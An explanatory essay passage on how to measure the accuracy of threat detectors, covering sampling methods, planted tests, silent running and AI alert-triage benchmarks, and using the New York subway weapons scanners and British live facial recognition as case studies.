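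The method fails when that belief is wrong. A detector may score a new kind of attack as low as ordinary activity, far below the threshold. If there were 20 such threats among the 973,000 accounts, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one. If it did include one, that account would count as 389 missed threats, and the estimated sensitivity would drop from 18% to 7%. Reports from victims or a different type of detector would be a better guide to finding such threats than the original detector's score.

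Importance sampling refines this idea by giving each case its own chance of selection, instead of assigning it to a group, and weighting each result accordingly. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) bases these chances partly on the classifier's predictions. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), which deals with very rare targets, notes that researchers generally consider importance sampling better than grouping at reducing random variation. Importance sampling still has trouble with threats that the detector confidently classifies as harmless, because they have a small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected.

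### Decisions that hide the outcome

Sometimes the response to a flag determines whether anyone sees the outcome, as in the prevention problem described earlier. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A judge releases some defendants and jails others, and only those released can fail to return to court. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, there is no record of what that person would have done.

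Comparing a model's predictions with the outcomes of released defendants is not enough, because judges notice things that the records leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which they call contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. It could work for accounts suspected of fraud as follows:

1. A company randomly assigns 1,000 suspicious accounts to each of two reviewers. The strict one closes 200, and 16 of the 800 she leaves open later commit fraud.
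2. The lenient one closes 100, so the outcomes of the other 900 are known.
3. The detector under test chooses another 100 of those 900 to close. The company does not need to close them, because it already knows what they did.
4. If ten of the remaining 800 committed fraud, the detector did better than the strict reviewer with the same number of closures.

The comparison gives no information about the 100 accounts that the lenient reviewer closed. It also requires an outcome that is common enough to count, so it suits fraud much better than school shootings. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tested on criminal justice data.

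### Designing a better test

#### Reviewers who do not know what was flagged

An evaluator mixes flagged and unflagged cases, removes the detector's scores and flags, and gives the same cases to two reviewers who work separately. The evaluator reveals which cases were flagged only after both reviewers have recorded their verdicts. This can show how often reviewers disagree, and it prevents the detector from influencing the verdicts used to judge it. Bono's trial with security analysts suggests how large that influence can be.

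Blind reviewers can still make the same mistakes as the detector if the evidence is misleading. Half the cases in the review sample may be flagged, compared with only one in 500 in practice, so the evaluator has to weight the results. Reviewers will also read private material from people who gave no cause for suspicion. Removing names and giving reviewers only the records they need reduces the intrusion, but a conversation about someone's marriage or illness may still identify them.

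#### Planted threats

Airport security software regularly inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the officer notices. It then reveals that the weapon was a test, so nobody searches the passenger. Planting threats gives a direct measure of sensitivity, because the evaluator knows how many threats there were. Sensitivity is otherwise the hardest measure to obtain.

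The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests the software on people instead of pictures. In the summer of 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among crowds of ordinary pedestrians. The volunteers were extras from acting agencies and under-18s from the police cadets. Each wore a barcoded badge that staff scanned on every walk, so the evaluators knew when each volunteer should have set off an alert.

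A planted test measures how well the detector finds the kind of threat that someone thought to plant. Actors told not to look at their phones are easier to recognise than a wanted man in a hood. Some tests could also endanger people. A fake gun alert at a school must never reach an officer who might act on it, and an employee who poses as a violent chatbot user needs a reliable way to stop the case before a referral. Even a careful test may involve people who never volunteered. The laboratory's volunteers consented, but the laboratory filled the rest of its watchlist with custody photographs of about 116,000 other people.

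#### Silent running

Before a detector goes into service, its owner can test it on live activity while hiding its flags from the people who handle cases. Engineers set the threshold in advance, store the flags, and compare them with what happens over the following weeks. This shows how many flags the detector would produce and, if outcomes become known independently, how many would be right. Because nobody acts on the flags, they can't prevent the threats or cause the arrests used to judge them.

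But a silent flag may concern a real attack. Ignoring credible threats against a school for a month to get clean data would be hard to justify. The owner therefore needs to set a rule beforehand for when someone must look at a flag and intervene. Each intervention makes the data a little less clean, so the evaluator should report those cases separately. Silent running suits frequent, recoverable events such as spam or failed logins. Another drawback is that it subjects people to monitoring that can't yet protect them.

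#### Random assignment

A company can test whether a flag helps by randomly choosing who receives it, or by using different thresholds at randomly chosen sites. The Los Angeles policing trial randomly assigned each day either an algorithm's maps or an analyst's. Because assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the flags or the threshold.

For rare and serious threats, a trial of this kind is usually impossible. For example, a chatbot company might want to test referrals by randomly reporting half of its borderline cases to the police. If one in 1,000 of these users would carry out an attack, and a referral prevents half of the attacks, the company would need roughly 47,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. It should expect about 47 attacks by users it had randomly chosen not to report, and it would have reported almost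 47,000 harmless users to the police.

Random assignment is easier to defend when neither option is clearly better and the consequences are small. A company could randomise whether analysts see an explanation with an alert, or whether a moderately suspicious login requires a second password.

#### Tracking every flag

The simplest design is a log like the one described for the Border Patrol. Each entry records the time, the score, the threshold and the exact claim, and later the outcome, its date and the evidence for it. If nobody can establish the outcome, the entry stays in the log as unknown. Analysts can use the log to measure precision, within limits set by the unknown cases, and to check whether a detector has become less reliable over time.

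Many organisations have no measure of how well their detection tools work. *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that British police make more than 300,000 searches a year for faces in recorded images. Inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much these searches helped, and generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

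A log of flags is also a list of suspects, most of them innocent. If officers can search it, a false flag from last year may become a reason to suspect the same person this year. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the log separate from operational databases, replacing names with codes, and deleting the link between each code and the person once the outcome is settled.

### Why laboratory scores mislead

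Most published accuracy figures come from tests on collected data, which are cheap and harm nobody. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues listed ten common errors in such tests and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Two were especially common:

- Sampling bias, which was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, means that the data do not represent what the detector will meet in use. Researchers may, for example, take harmless phone apps from Google's store and malicious ones from elsewhere. A classifier can then score well by learning to recognise Google's store.
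- Data snooping, in 73% of the papers, means that the detector had access during training to information it would not have in practice.

The other errors include testing only in the laboratory and ignoring the base rate.

*TESSERACT* (2019), by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, examined one form of snooping. Researchers often shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so a malware detector may be trained on a virus discovered in December and tested on related viruses from the previous March. In use, it would have to recognise the December virus after training only on earlier ones. Published scores had reached 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. The paper showed that Android malware detectors performed much worse when every training example was older than every test example and the test set contained a realistic share of malware.

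Easy cases distort results too. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, researchers who collect sick and healthy patients separately tend to choose people whose condition is unusually clear. Such a study also can't measure precision, because the researchers decided how many sick people to include. The security equivalent is testing a detector on famous attacks and quiet office traffic.

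#### Tests of AI alert triage in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations avoid some of these errors. Chen and colleagues tested their system on later alerts, Turcotte and colleagues tested theirs in live use, and Bono planted mistakes. But the first two studies treated analysts' decisions as the correct answers.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting data by date, for example training on the earliest 70% and testing on the rest, and reporting how performance declines over time. They also grade studies by the strength of their setting, ranking live operations highest, then public data sets, then small or artificial ones. Studies of one important task, linking separate alerts into a single attack, relied overwhelmingly on public data sets or simulations.

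Tsegai and colleagues' alert-triage benchmark shows that a careful test can still be too easy. The systems could not see the correct answers, which came from a record of the simulated attack rather than from analysts' opinions. The benchmark also kept roughly the original mix of alerts instead of making half of them attacks. Even so, 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack, compared with about 0.01% at the Illinois research centre. Tsegai and colleagues' own system caught 96.9% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. With the same error rates and the Illinois base rate, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be for real attacks.

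A high score on the benchmark also doesn't prove that a system can investigate, because two rules about faulty web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest, without investigating any, would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false flags. This isn't a fair rival to the AI systems, since nobody could have picked those rules without knowing the answers. The five simpler systems' many misses are more informative than a high score, because they occurred despite such a strong pattern.

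### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations. Over 30 days they scanned 2,749 people, recovered 12 knives and no guns, and recorded 118 false positives, according to CBS News.

The police gave the false-positive rate as 4.29%, which is the 118 false alerts divided by the number of scans. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, gave it as 90%, which is roughly 118 divided by all 130 alerts. Both calculations are correct, but only the police figure approximates a false-positive rate. The 90% figure is the share of alerts that were false, which means precision was about 9%.

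The two figures give opposite impressions because nearly everyone who enters a subway station is harmless. At the same rate, a million passengers would set off about 43,000 false alarms. A passenger deciding whether to walk through the scanner needs the first figure, while an officer about to search someone needs the second.

Neither figure measures how many weapons the scanners missed. The police found no guns, but there may have been none to find, and the published results include no searches of passengers who passed without an alert. Passengers could also refuse a scan, and someone with a gun had a good reason to do so. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police statement did not say how many people refused, how long each scan took or how many officers the test required. Police also gave no details about the 12 knives, according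 to a news report on ArcaMax. If some were legal pocketknives, even 9% overstates how often an alert found a threat.

An early dispute about face recognition in London concerned the same choice of denominator. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex researchers attended six police trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the study, attacked it. The force preferred to measure errors as a share of all faces scanned, which made the system look far more accurate.

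### Live face recognition in Britain

British police now report very few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Greater Manchester Police report one misidentified person in over a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026). Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces after resuming deployments in April 2026 and received 173 alerts, which led to 57 arrests. None of the alerts was false, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

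Zero false alerts is weaker evidence of accuracy when the system has scanned few faces. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead had no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,500. That would meet the trial's target of 1 in 1,000, but it is a hundred times the Metropolitan Police's rate.

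All these counts depend on somebody discovering the error. Essex Police classify an alert as a "confirmed true alert" only after an officer has spoken to the person and confirmed their identity. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts, so for the other 30 the force may have had only two similar pictures. In the worst case, where all 30 were wrong, precision would be 83% instead of 100%, and the false-alert rate would be about 1 in 12,000. The true figures are probably much better.

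#### Two tests of sensitivity

Ordinary deployments can't show how many wanted people walk past unrecognised, because nobody knows they were there. Two tests used planted volunteers to estimate this for the software that Essex uses, and their results were very different.

The National Physical Laboratory ran the software on the 2022 recordings, in which the volunteers walked past the cameras 3,988 times. It measured recognition with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, and removed them to measure false alerts. The watchlist had about 180,000 other pictures, far more than police normally use.

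| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts | False-alert rate, black volunteers | False-alert rate, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.18% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A smaller watchlist offers fewer chances of a false match. The laboratory therefore estimated that, at a threshold of 55, the false match rate would be about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 pictures on the watchlist and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800.

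University of Cambridge researchers tested the system in live use by having 188 actors walk past marked police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False alerts were extremely rare.

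The reason for the gap between 89% and 51% is uncertain. The laboratory's recordings were made on bright, sunny days, and its watchlist photographs were taken in good lighting on the same day as the walks. It also tested the software with other cameras, while the Cambridge researchers tested the vans, cameras and settings that Essex used. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how Essex's system performed on the street in 2025, and the laboratory figure to what the software can do in good conditions. Before the Cambridge results, Essex had reported one false alert in 383,356 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The system could have achieved that record while missing half of the wanted people who walked by, because a count of false alerts doesn't include missed matches.

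The laboratory's false-alert estimates do not match the field figures well either. At the estimated rate of 1 in 57,000, Essex should have had about six false alerts among 353,000 faces, with about a 1 in 500 chance of having none. Its watchlists may have been smaller than 1,800, the supplier may have improved the software, or some errors may have gone unnoticed. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from seven false alerts involving only three people. The published rates imply that five of those alerts came from one black woman who walked past repeatedly.

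#### Differences between groups

The laboratory called the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people, which is too few for almost any difference to be significant. At 50 and below, where there were more false alerts, the differences were significant. At a threshold of 40, black women had a false-alert rate of 10.2%, compared with 0.2% for white women. The test therefore shows that a higher threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, but not that the remaining ones are equally common in each group.

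Essex Police say the two studies found no evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies anyone. This is true at the threshold the force uses, but it is too broad a summary of the laboratory's results.

The Cambridge researchers found a different imbalance. The system recognised black people on the watchlist significantly more often than others. Computer Weekly reported that Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said a black offender passing the cameras in Essex is therefore more likely to be identified. The laboratory saw a similar pattern, with 94% of black men and 86% of white men recognised, but could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

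Essex paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and later decided to keep the threshold at 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had told the force that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, which was not necessarily worthwhile. The 1.7% applies to the few passers-by who are on the watchlist, while the 0.23% applies to everyone else and comes from the test with a watchlist of 180,000 pictures. If 100 people in a crowd of 100,000 were on a list that size, the change would catch about two more of them and add about 230 false alerts. With a list of 1,800 pictures, it would add about two false alerts.

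### What a detector report should state

A reader can't work out these consequences from a single accuracy figure. Any published evaluation, including the safety report that OpenAI has promised for 2027, should contain at least the following:

- **The population.** Who or what did the detector examine, where and over what period? The report should say whether people could avoid the detector, as subway passengers could, and what counted as one case.
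- **The threshold.** The score that raised a flag, any changes to it during the test and, for face recognition, the size of the watchlist.
- **The counts.** How many cases the detector examined and flagged, and how many flags proved right, wrong or impossible to settle. With these numbers readers can calculate both false alerts per person and false alerts per flag.
- **How people established the outcomes.** This includes what evidence they used, whether they knew about the flag, and how many unflagged cases they checked. If they checked none, the report should give no figure for sensitivity.
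- **The uncertainty.** For the audit of a million accounts, "sensitivity 17%" would be misleading without the range of 3.5% to 89%. The report should also show how the results would change if the unsettled cases were all right or all wrong.
- **Error rates by group.** False alerts and missed threats need separate figures, with the number of people behind each one, so that a difference too small to detect does not pass for no difference.
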